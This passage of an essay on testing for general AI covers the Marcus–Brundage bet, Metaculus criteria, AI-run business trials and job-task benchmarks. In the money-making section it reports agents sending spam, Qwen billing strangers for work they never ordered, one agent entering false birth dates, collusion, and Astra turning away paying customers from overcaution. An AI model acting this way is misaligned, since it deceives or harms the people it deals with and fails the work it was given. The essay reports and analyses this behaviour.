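That count combines the achievements of three models. Under the question's terms, the achievements must come from "a single unified software system", as the researcher Andy Matuschak records in his notes, and the system must be able to explain its SAT reasoning or report on its progress during the game. The AGI Society likewise does not credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes solution, because OpenAI's internal model found it. GPT-3 is also a doubtful entry, because its best published score on the original Winograd set was 89.7% and it did much worse on a harder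 version. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which outsiders cannot check because developers do not publish what they train on.

A current model could probably meet those three conditions by itself. The Atari game condition may remain unmet partly because few people have a reason to try it. A specialised program had completed the game's first level by 2018, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play.

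The two lists produce very different forecasts. In October 2025 the typical Metaculus forecaster expected the weak conditions to be met in August 2027 and the strong ones in October 2033. By March 2026 the strong date had moved to September 2032, according to the Longterm Wiki. Even the strong list may not describe what people mean by AGI. The Manifold prediction market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that its creator would not be comfortable calling the first qualifying system AGI. Only a handful of people had traded in it, but the worry is reasonable, because a system that could not acquire new abilities might still build the car and pass the exams.

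Requiring a system to meet every condition also means that the hardest one determines when it passes the list. For example, a clumsy gripper could delay a pass on the whole list by making the system fail the model car task. A general system with a 90% chance of passing each of four unrelated tasks would pass all four only 66% of the time. With the same chance on each of ten such tasks, it would pass at least eight 93% of the time.

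### What a list adds

How demanding a list is depends heavily on how closely its tasks are related. If a system has a 50% chance of passing each of ten tasks and the results are independent, its chance of passing eight or more is (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 5.5%. If it always either passes all ten or fails all ten, that chance is 50%.

The strength of a pass as evidence also depends on whether the task results are independent. The evaluator in the trainable-task example expected 90% of general systems to pass and 60% of the others. Suppose she sets ten tasks with those pass rates and requires eight passes. If the results are independent within each group, 93% of general systems will qualify and 17% of the others. Success then raises her belief that a system is general from 20% to 58%, compared with 27% for the single task. If every system either passes all ten tasks or fails all ten, success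 raises it only to 27%, because the other nine tasks add no information.

Real lists fall somewhere between these extremes. Most of the Marcus–Brundage tasks consist of reading and writing, so a better language model would probably improve at several of them at once. For the same reason, a list of ten written exams would be less thorough than it looked. The film and the video game are useful additions because fluent prose helps little with either.

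Lists also become weaker evidence once they are public, because developers can train systems for the tasks. If developers worked on each task until 85% of non-general systems could pass it, 82% of those systems would pass at least eight of the ten. Success would then leave the evaluator's belief that a system is general at 22%, barely higher than before the test. Ten tasks are better than one mainly because training for ten takes more work.

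Forecasters seem to have understood how much harder the whole list is than its parts. In early 2025, Metaculus users gave Brundage a 17% chance on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. On related questions, the site showed a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and 90% that it would convert arbitrary proofs. The later deadline on those questions explains some of the gap. Much of the rest must come from the prize-calibre tasks, since Brundage cannot reach eight tasks without at least two of the last four.

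### Moving the goalposts

Each time a machine passed one of these tests, people proposed harder ones, and many observers regard this as a refusal to admit that machines have succeeded. In the Scientific American essay, Deni Ellis Béchard recounts a friend's argument that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. Béchard also notes that GPT-4.5's success at the Turing test barely made the news. Hofstadter, whose own guess about chess had been wrong, came to think that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical as soon as a machine acquires it, to keep humans special.

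Some academics agree that the original standard has been met. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that four scholars there, from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, concluded that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of shifting the debate. It says he helped to develop a definition of AGI based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, then moved to his own ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The dates do not support this sequence. Marcus published the ten tasks in 2024 and the definition came out in 2025, so he did not invent a new test after Astra passed an old one. Forrester is right, though, that he has endorsed two standards of very different difficulty and now cites the harder one.

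Criteria for AGI can also become easier to meet. Forrester's own criterion, published in August 2025, defines "competent AGI" as software that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. That would include many systems that others call narrow.

Defenders of the revisions say that researchers have learned something each time a system passed a test. Deep Blue showed that a system without general ability could play superb chess, which means that, in terms of the earlier calculation, the pass rate for non-general systems was much higher than people had supposed. Anyone who then gave chess less weight was correcting a mistake. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge says there is nothing wrong with inventing new tests for each new model.

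*Do we already have AGI?* (Todd, 2026), written before Astra, argued that AI had not met the leading definitions of AGI. Todd said AI was superhuman at recalling information but worse than almost everyone at managing a project longer than a couple of days, learning from long experience, and dealing with people trying to cheat it. He also mentioned that the best models could not beat children at Pokémon. That example is less convincing now that Astra can finish Portal, but the point about long projects does not depend on video games. Todd worries that announcing AGI too early will make people complacent. If they are told AGI is already here and life is much the same, they may conclude that it was never worth worrying about.

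Whether a revision is fair depends on what prompted it. Critics of Deep Blue could point out that it only played chess. That objection is much weaker against current models, because a model that passes one test often passes dozens of others, and each pass makes narrow training a less plausible explanation. Someone who decides after every pass that a non-general system could have done it, but never names one that has, makes their claim impossible to refute.

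Sceptics can avoid the suspicion by fixing their criteria before the evidence comes in. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who had objected to an early version of the proof task in the Marcus–Brundage bet, made his own wager after mocking the predictions about AI in March 2025. By August 2026 he had conceded that AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

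### Tests that most people would fail

Readers had already thought of Forrester's complaint about superintelligence on the day of the bet. One of them replied to Marcus and Brundage that few people can write Pulitzer-calibre books or make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. No human being has all of these abilities. George Bernard Shaw won an Oscar for screenwriting and a Nobel Prize, but his Nobel was for literature rather than a discovery.

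The bettors knew this, and described four of their tasks as expected of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. They said eight passes would be strong evidence of generality, which does not imply that a system with fewer passes lacks it. Later accounts have blurred the differences between these levels. Roytburg, for example, presents the list as a way to make tangible the abilities of a well-educated adult, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

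Metaculus has a milder version of the problem. Its weak list is supposed to contain tasks that a typical college-educated person can easily complete, but one of them is to score at the 75th percentile on the SAT, which about three-quarters of the students who take it fail to do. The strong list includes a 57-subject exam that covers law, medicine and physics. Non-specialists recruited online averaged 34.5% on it, and experts would average an estimated 90% or so if each answered only the questions in their own field. The pass mark for one machine is therefore about what a whole panel of experts would score.

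Such a test can still produce useful evidence, but only when a system passes it. Suppose that 2% of general systems and 0.1% of other systems could write a prize-calibre screenplay. A pass would raise the evaluator's belief that the system is general from 20% to 83%, while a failure would lower it only to 19.7%. Critics who cite an AI's failure to win an Oscar as evidence that it is not general give that failure too much weight.

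One argument for comparing AI with people well above the average is that employers hire specialists rather than people at random, as Todd observes. Google DeepMind's scale, one of several definitions he describes, compares AI with people skilled at the task. It calls a system "competent AGI" when it matches the median of that group and "expert AGI" at the 90th percentile. This standard is sensible for deciding whether a machine could replace a particular worker, but applying it to every occupation at once again demands more than any individual can do, a problem MIRI also saw with its vocational exams.

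The difficulty labels in Marcus and Brundage's bet suggest a better way to report its result, with a separate score for each level. A system that did all six ordinary and expert tasks but none of the other four would lose the bet for Brundage. Yet it could write a sound legal brief, a bug-free 10,000-line program and an obituary fit for The New York Times, which is more than almost any person can do.

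## Does making money show general ability?

Someone running a business has to find out what customers want, deal with suppliers, set prices, keep accounts and recover from mistakes. This combines many of the abilities on researchers' lists, and the bank balance provides a score without a panel of judges. Several groups have begun testing AI agents by giving them money and telling them to make more.

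### A million dollars from $100,000

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed the best-known test of this kind in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). An AI would get $100,000 to invest and an instruction to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". It would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the advertising. A person could approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts, but the AI would do the rest.

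Suleyman wrote that he wanted to know what a machine could do in the world, not whether it was intelligent as such. He meant the test as a warning that AI was about to transform the economy, and he called a system that could pass it "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he expected long before AGI. Anyone who cites a pass as proof of AGI therefore needs to argue separately that only a general system could have made the money.

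"Make $1 million" could also describe very different tests. If it refers to revenue, an agent could pass without making a profit by buying $100,000 of goods, selling them at cost, and repeating this nine times. If the $100,000 has to grow to $1 million, the agent needs a return of 47% a month for six months, or 115% a month for three.

Suleyman did not specify how many attempts the AI gets, whether the cost of running it counts as an expense, or which human sellers to compare it with. He was also vague about what it means for a person to "approve" steps, which matters because an experienced shopkeeper who vetoed every bad idea would be supplying much of the business judgement.

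In July 2023, Suleyman thought an AI might be able to do this in as little as two years. More than three years later, nobody appears to have published a successful attempt. The closest trials used much less money, ran for much less time, or took place in a simulation.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The trial closest to Suleyman's idea is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, published the results on December 5, 2026. Three leading models each devised and ran five real businesses.

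Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business started with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and a browser. The rules barred the agents from sending sales messages to strangers. The agents had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something customers could not get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours.

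| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have ranked first.

Astra came closest to that strategy. According to Faisal, it spent only $65 advertising each business, would not accept the terms of service of websites it needed, and turned away paying customers because it took the delivery rule too literally. Andon Labs concluded that Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

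Fable looks more like a competent trader, although it ranked second. Strangers paid it for same-day funeral programmes and for energy reports that builders need for permits, but finding these customers was expensive. Fable's five businesses took in $698 and spent about $1,711, so they recovered 41 cents of every dollar spent. The funeral business had the highest revenue of all 15 businesses, $338, and also the largest loss.

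Every sale in the trial came through Google Ads. Faisal reports that 1.7% of clicks on Fable's ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. With the same clicks and order sizes, a 4% rate would have raised Fable's revenue to about $1,640, close to breaking even. Fifteen losses out of fifteen might therefore make the result look more hopeless than it is. But these figures leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

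The trial also ran only from Monday to Thursday, which left almost no time for repeat customers, recommendations or a second idea if the first one failed. Many human founders would be losing money after four days too.

### Longer trials with human staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent based on Claude. The business had the same starting sum as Suleyman's test. Luna chose the products and prices, as Bloomberg reported in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The stock included the word game Bananagrams and Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*.

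About five months later, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and had to buy a soda from Luna by phone because the human clerk was not allowed to sell it.

New shops often lose money in their first months, so the $40,000 loss is not strong evidence of failure by itself. The bigger problem is that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, Luna, because that cost would recur every month, unlike the cost of opening.

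Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona, shows how much the length of a trial can matter. The headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the first two weeks. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's running costs matched or exceeded the takings. Some early customers may have come because an AI was in charge, and that attraction would fade.

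The café's accounts also reflect the performance of more than one model. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* says that Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before Andon Labs replaced it with GPT.

The best result comes from a smaller business, an AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs put in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". After a year, he doubted that humans could do much better.

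Petersson has an obvious interest in that verdict, but it is plausible. An office vending machine has customers in the same building every day, and they can ask for what they want. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that customers of the company's machines could send requests to the agents over Slack, and that its staff could help with ordering and restocking for a fee.

Even this kind of business can go wrong when customers are hostile. According to Slashdot, Wall Street Journal reporters talked one AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock.

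### Simulated companies

A simulation can run a year of trading in much less time and repeat it under the same rules. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, restock the machine and pay a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

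GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 is in the top ten, probably because they are newer.

A growth rate means little without the starting sum, because small sums are easier to multiply. An owner with $100,000, for example, could not usefully put it all into one vending machine. Astra multiplied its money by 31, but that is not necessarily a better result than the tenfold growth in Suleyman's test.

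Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes a more useful comparison with Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the simulated year, about four times Astra's score. The estimate is not based on results from people who took the test, and an ordinary person might do much worse. The best AI score has been rising by $822 a month. At that pace it would take almost five years to reach $63,000, though progress could easily speed up or stall.

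Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, point out that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench and may reward promises that no real wholesaler would believe. An agent could then score well by persuading the model.

CEO-Bench relies almost entirely on explicit rules instead. For example, each simulated customer subscribes only if the product's quality exceeds the minimum they accept at that price. The agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large clients. It has to infer how satisfied its customers are from cancellations, complaints and social media posts. Competitors keep raising customers' expectations.

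Each of the 16 models had three attempts, and only three models finished any of them with more money than they started with. In their best attempts, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the tenfold growth Suleyman asked for, though in a simulation and over a longer period.

A simple program that used no language model ended with $15.8 million. It kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted its computing capacity to recent use. The comparison somewhat favoured the program, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions and reported the best, while each agent had to learn the market as it went along. Still, the program could only run this one imaginary company, so in this simulation, at least, multiplying money more than fifteenfold does not require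 general ability.

The agents could also do much better in principle, since Chen and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable balance is around $2.2 billion. They did not test GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may have narrowed the gap.

Two further experiments show that such scores are sensitive to the test conditions. When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested finished above its starting balance. Investments in customers or research had less time to pay off, which is a reason to be cautious about results from MMM-Bench, which lasts only 77 hours. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse when Chen and colleagues replaced their own simple harness with commercial ones built for programming.

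### How much luck could explain

An agent with no business skill could pass Suleyman's test by gambling. In a fair gamble, the expected final balance equals the initial stake. Let p be the probability of ending with $1 million. Since the agent cannot end with less than nothing, its expected balance is at least p × $1,000,000. That expectation is $100,000, so

p ≤ $100,000 / $1,000,000 = 10%

The limit applies to any sequence of fair bets. The simplest way to reach it is to stake everything on one bet that pays ten times the stake and wins one time in ten. If a casino's cut lowers the average return to 95 cents per dollar, the chance of success only falls from 10% to 9.5%.

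A 10% chance of passing without skill is already high for a single attempt, and in 20 independent attempts at the fair gamble, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. On average, two of the 20 agents would win, and the group would get back the $2 million it staked. A press release about one of the winners would report that a machine turned $100,000 into $1 million and leave out the other attempts.

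If 20 developers each try once and only the successful ones announce their results, the public sees the same thing as when one company tries 20 times and announces only its successes.

Suleyman's requirement to use a retail platform prevents an agent from passing by gambling at a casino, but it could still pass by luck. For example, it could spend the whole $100,000 on a toy that has a one in ten chance of becoming a craze. This would take some real work with manufacturers and advertisers, so a pass would show more than a winning bet at roulette, but it wouldn't show that the agent was good at choosing products.

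Testers can guard against luck by fixing the number of attempts in advance and publishing every result. If an agent must succeed in at least three of five attempts, a gambler with a 10% chance each time would pass 0.9% of the time, while a skilled agent that succeeds in half its attempts would pass 50% of the time.

The odds formula used earlier for single tasks shows how much this change helps. An evaluator who starts with a 20% belief that the agent is skilled should raise it to 56% after one success in one attempt, or to 94% after three successes in five attempts.

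This stricter test would require $500,000, and it works only if the attempts are independent. Five copies of one model that opened shops in the same December might all bet on the same toy. They would then succeed or fail together, and a gambler's chance of passing would go back to 10%. Varying the products, markets and months would make the repetition more informative.

Publishing every run also prevents a misleading choice of average. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in its best attempt at CEO-Bench but went bankrupt in the other two, at around day 190. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, its mean result is $3.8 million and its median is zero. The mean might satisfy an investor who could afford a hundred such companies, but a founder with only one would care more that two of the three runs ended in bankruptcy.

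### Profit from spam and deceit

MMM-Bench's ban on sales messages to strangers had a good reason. In August 2026, Bottleneck Labs, which runs experiments on autonomous agents, tried a similar test without that ban. It gave each of seven agents $300, a computer, a bank account, an email address and 72 hours to make as much money as they could (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026).

The agents earned nothing except $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Running the models cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent, so each agent would have had to more than double its $300 to cover its costs. Several were inactive most of the time, and Meta's Muse paused for over 40 hours in a row.

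Other agents were active but misdirected their effort. The seven agents sent 2,797 emails in total. Grok offered a CV-rewriting service to hundreds of people who had posted in an online thread for job seekers, and one of them complained of getting about three messages a day.

Qwen 3.8 sold code audits. After it ran into limits on its email, it sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. In its recorded reasoning, it described such an invoice as "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

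If even one recipient had paid the largest invoice, for $599, Qwen would have finished with more money than any of the other six agents, and a judge who looked only at bank balances would have called it the best at business.

In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent with 24 hours to expand an existing iPhone app used a subtler trick. It spent $99.50 on a campaign for 50 paid testers and set it up to reward them for buying the app. An agent could meet a revenue target in the same way, by giving investors' money to customers who then spend most of it on its product. This would not work with a profit target, because the agent would lose a little money on each exchange.

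Whether dishonest profits should count depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant as a warning, they should count, because an AI that could make $1 million by fraud would be at least as alarming as one that could make it honestly. Suleyman expected systems that passed his test to be able to hack and to degrade rivals, as well as do everyday tasks such as planning birthday parties.

Profits from fraud are usually weaker evidence of general ability than profits from legitimate business. Spam can make money through volume, without product design, negotiation or judgement. If sending email costs almost nothing, a clumsy fraud can be profitable even if it fools only one person in ten thousand. A long and careful deception is stronger evidence because it requires planning and an understanding of other people.

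Similarly, two agents that collude to keep prices high can both earn more without either getting better at business. ZenML lists collusion, along with lying and power-seeking, among the misbehaviour seen in Andon Labs' deployments.

Testers can respond by banning some methods, subtracting refunds and fines, and reporting violations alongside profit. But rules affect honest and dishonest agents differently. In MMM-Bench, Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused because it would be "a false statement about identity". A scrupulous agent may therefore get stuck where an equally able but less scrupulous one continues, and anyone looking only at profit could conclude that the scrupulous agent is less able.

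### Help and obstacles from outside

An agent's profit partly depends on what its operator provides. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease for Luna's shop in an area with plenty of passers-by, and human clerks do the physical work. One clerk, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum, in remarks that Slashdot reprints, "It's almost like I'm running the store". When Luna tells him to check something in the back, Carson sometimes ignores the instruction because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended. Good decisions like this improve the shop's accounts, and the gains then appear as the AI's results.

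The usual reply is that human founders also depend on employees, banks and relatives. That is a good reason to allow help, if the agent pays the market price for it and someone records which decisions humans made. A better check would be to give the same shop and staff to a human manager for a few months, and then let the staff run it without a manager. If the staff earned as much on their own as they did under Luna, the shop's takings would not be evidence of Luna's ability.

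Agents can also fail money-making tests because of obstacles that have little to do with business ability. In Bottleneck Labs' 24-hour trial, the agent could not post on Reddit, and login errors kept it from placing advertisements. It also tried to issue itself a payment card, but the bank's system for doing so was broken, which Bottleneck Labs had not noticed beforehand.

Suleyman's rules handle this better than a complete ban on human help would, because they let a person open the bank account and sign the contracts. Faisal says that MMM-Bench's rules allowed no human help, but also that Astra filed 21 requests for it and that Neon completed tasks that the other models passed to a person. Without a record of what that person did, nobody outside Andon Labs can tell how independent each agent was.

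### Most people would fail too

Very few people, even among those who run shops for a living, could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. Suleyman's threshold is therefore far too high for a test of AGI, because a system could match almost everyone and still fail it.

Suleyman can reply that he never meant the test to detect AGI. A defender of the test can also argue, as with prize-calibre screenplays, that a pass would still be strong evidence of general ability if non-general systems were even less likely to pass than general ones.

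It is doubtful that making money shows general ability. Specialised trading programs have earned far more than $1 million without being able to do anything else. A company's earnings also depend on its capital, customers and legal rights, so raising the target does not solve the problem. This applies both to the billion-dollar company that the podcast host Lex Fridman suggested as a criterion in his March 2026 interview with Jensen Huang, and to the $100 billion in profits that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used as a threshold for AGI.

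The test can also be too easy because an AI can be copied. A developer could divide the $100,000 among 1,000 copies of an agent, each of which would only have to turn $100 into $1,000. Together they would meet Suleyman's target. He would be right to regard that as a major economic event, but it would show only that the agent could run a very small business.

A more informative target would require the agent to finish with more money, after paying for its own computing, than human sellers, a program that follows a few simple rules, and an account that nobody touches. All would start with the same money and have the same amount of time, and the number of attempts would be fixed in advance.

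So far, leading models have done worse than the untouched account in MMM-Bench, and somewhat older ones have done worse than the simple program in CEO-Bench. Neither trial included human sellers, whose results would make the models' results much easier to interpret. If fifteen people with $1,000 each and the same 77 hours also lost about $200 apiece, Fable's performance would be normal for a beginner.

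## Can an AI do a person's job without help?

Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005) as a replacement for the Turing test. AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the share of those jobs they can do acceptably measures their progress. As MIRI points out, Nilsson relaxed the rule later in the paper so that programs only need to be able to automate a job, whether or not anyone uses them for it, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. He argued for building "educable" systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program for every occupation.

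OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires higher-quality work than Nilsson's test, since the system must outperform people and not just do acceptable work, but it is more lenient about breadth because the system can still fail at some of that work.

Neither definition specifies how to count the work. Suppose desk work makes up 45% of working hours but 60% of wages, and an AI outperforms people at all desk work and at nothing else. The AI meets the charter's standard if the judge counts wages, but not if the judge counts hours.

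The economic value of a task also changes when machines take it over. If an AI does bookkeeping for almost nothing, the price of bookkeeping falls, and the work that still needs people becomes a larger part of the economy. An AI could therefore keep improving without ever doing "most" of the work that is valuable at the time. Judges could avoid this by using the occupations and wages of a fixed year, which would also solve Nilsson's buggy-whip problem.

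The human side of the comparison is just as vague, since "humans" could even include people who use AI themselves. After a model overtakes lawyers who work without it, lawyers who use it may still outperform the model alone for years.

Nilsson's test refers to jobs, while OpenAI's charter refers to work. The difference matters because a job is a bundle of tasks, and an AI that could do 95% of the tasks in every occupation might still be unable to fill a single position. The two definitions also treat physical work differently. Nilsson's test clearly includes it, because people are paid to clean offices and repair roofs. Under the charter, a system without a body could still qualify if physical work turned out to be the smaller part of the total.

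### Ng's undisclosed job

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed the Turing-AGI Test, which resembles hiring a remote worker. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with an internet connection, a web browser and video-calling software. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. The subject might, for example, train as a call-centre operator and then take calls while getting feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

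Ng objects to fixed benchmarks because developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly, and because each covers only a narrow part of intelligence. A judge who can set any task avoids both problems. The training period is even better, because the AI must learn a job during the test, as Nilsson wanted.

One assignment cannot show that a system is general. An AI that could do half of all remote jobs would pass half the time if the judge picked a job at random. With five unrelated jobs, it would pass all five only 3% of the time (0.5⁵), while an AI that could do 90% of remote jobs would pass all five 59% of the time. Ng does not say how many assignments the judge should set, or how experienced the human professional should be in the chosen job. A programmer with two days of call-centre training would be much easier to match than someone who has worked at a call centre for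 ten years.

Ng thought AI systems might all fail the test, and that this would be useful because it would calm the hype around AGI. Nobody appears to have published a trial, which would be expensive because each assignment takes days and needs human professionals for comparison. Researchers have mostly used prepared tasks instead.

### Documents and freelance projects

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers, from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. OpenAI chose them because most of their work is digital. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task requires a finished product, such as a legal brief, a care plan or a spreadsheet, and takes a professional about seven hours on average. Another expert in the same occupation compares the AI's product with a professional's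 without knowing which is which. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led at first with 47.6%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4, which means that experts preferred the human's product in about 17% of comparisons. The score doesn't measure what share of the jobs GPT-5.4 could do, or what share of the tasks it could do to an employer's satisfaction. An AI exactly as good as the professionals would score a little over 50%, because ties count in its favour. For example, it would score 55% if 10% of comparisons were ties.

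The score also counts all losses equally. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's failures judged about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. An employer might prefer a slightly worse worker who never made such mistakes. GDPval's instructions are unusually complete. When OpenAI removed some of the context from them, GPT-5 did worse because it had to work out what the task required.

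OpenAI did not report a GDPval score when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether the model meets the economic standard in OpenAI's definition of AGI. Even a very high score would not have settled this, because GDPval tests individual pieces of work from 44 occupations, while the definition in OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work.

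The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects, including architectural plans, animations, video games and data analysis. Freelancers had already completed these projects for clients, and half of the projects took more than 11.5 hours. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

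The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Agents often failed for reasons that had little to do with expertise, such as handing in corrupt files, leaving out parts of the work, or producing a video much shorter than the client had asked for. These results predate Astra by almost a year, so current agents probably do better, but the results are still useful for comparing the two tests.

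GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects acceptably. The freelance projects are longer, which explains some of this gap, but half of them took people no more than 11.5 hours, not far above GDPval's average. The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval mostly requires documents, slides and spreadsheets, while many of the freelance projects involve video, sound or three-dimensional design. One serious flaw can also make a whole project unacceptable, whereas a flawed GDPval product can still win if the human's product has a worse flaw.

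The Remote Labor Index also favours human workers. Its projects come from freelancers who finished them, so the humans in effect score 100%. Other freelancers, chosen at random, would have failed some of the same projects. Nobody knows how many, so the AI's score cannot be read as a percentage of ordinary human performance.

### Two newer benchmarks

OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, included results on two further tests. It listed Agents' Last Exam under computer use and AutomationBench under professional work.

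| Model | Agents' Last Exam | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.7% | 17.4% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, but the gaps between them are very different. Astra scored about six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Agents' Last Exam and more than twice as high on AutomationBench. Astra could look like a modest improvement or a breakthrough, depending on which column a reader looked at.

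These are also best-case figures, because OpenAI tried its models at several levels of effort and reported the highest score on each test. That is reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but a customer who uses the ordinary setting may get worse results. The scores date from September 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

GDPval's score is a percentage of expert comparisons, the Remote Labor Index's is a percentage of completed projects, and the other two tests' scores are percentages of each benchmark's own tasks. Scores of 83% on one test and 2.5% on another can therefore both be accurate, but none of the four tests measures the percentage of a job that AI can do.

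### How a time horizon works

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to put all results on a scale that people already understand, the time a task takes a person. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure, which has four steps.

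To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task.

The AI agent attempts each task six times, usually with the same instructions and tools as the human participants. Software scores the results, and staff check suspicious successes for cheating.

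**Fitting a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls.

The formula gives 50% when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

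For example, METR published a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points determine the curve, with b at about 0.815. The curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at an eight-hour task about 26% of the time.

Many people misunderstand the term "time horizon". A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The consistent successes are useful to an employer mainly if they can find out which tasks those are.

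METR wants long tasks in which later work depends on earlier discoveries, such as fixing a complicated program in which every repair exposes a new fault. A long list of short tasks, such as a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, doesn't count as a long task, because a thousand people could each do one.

### GPT-6 Astra's horizon

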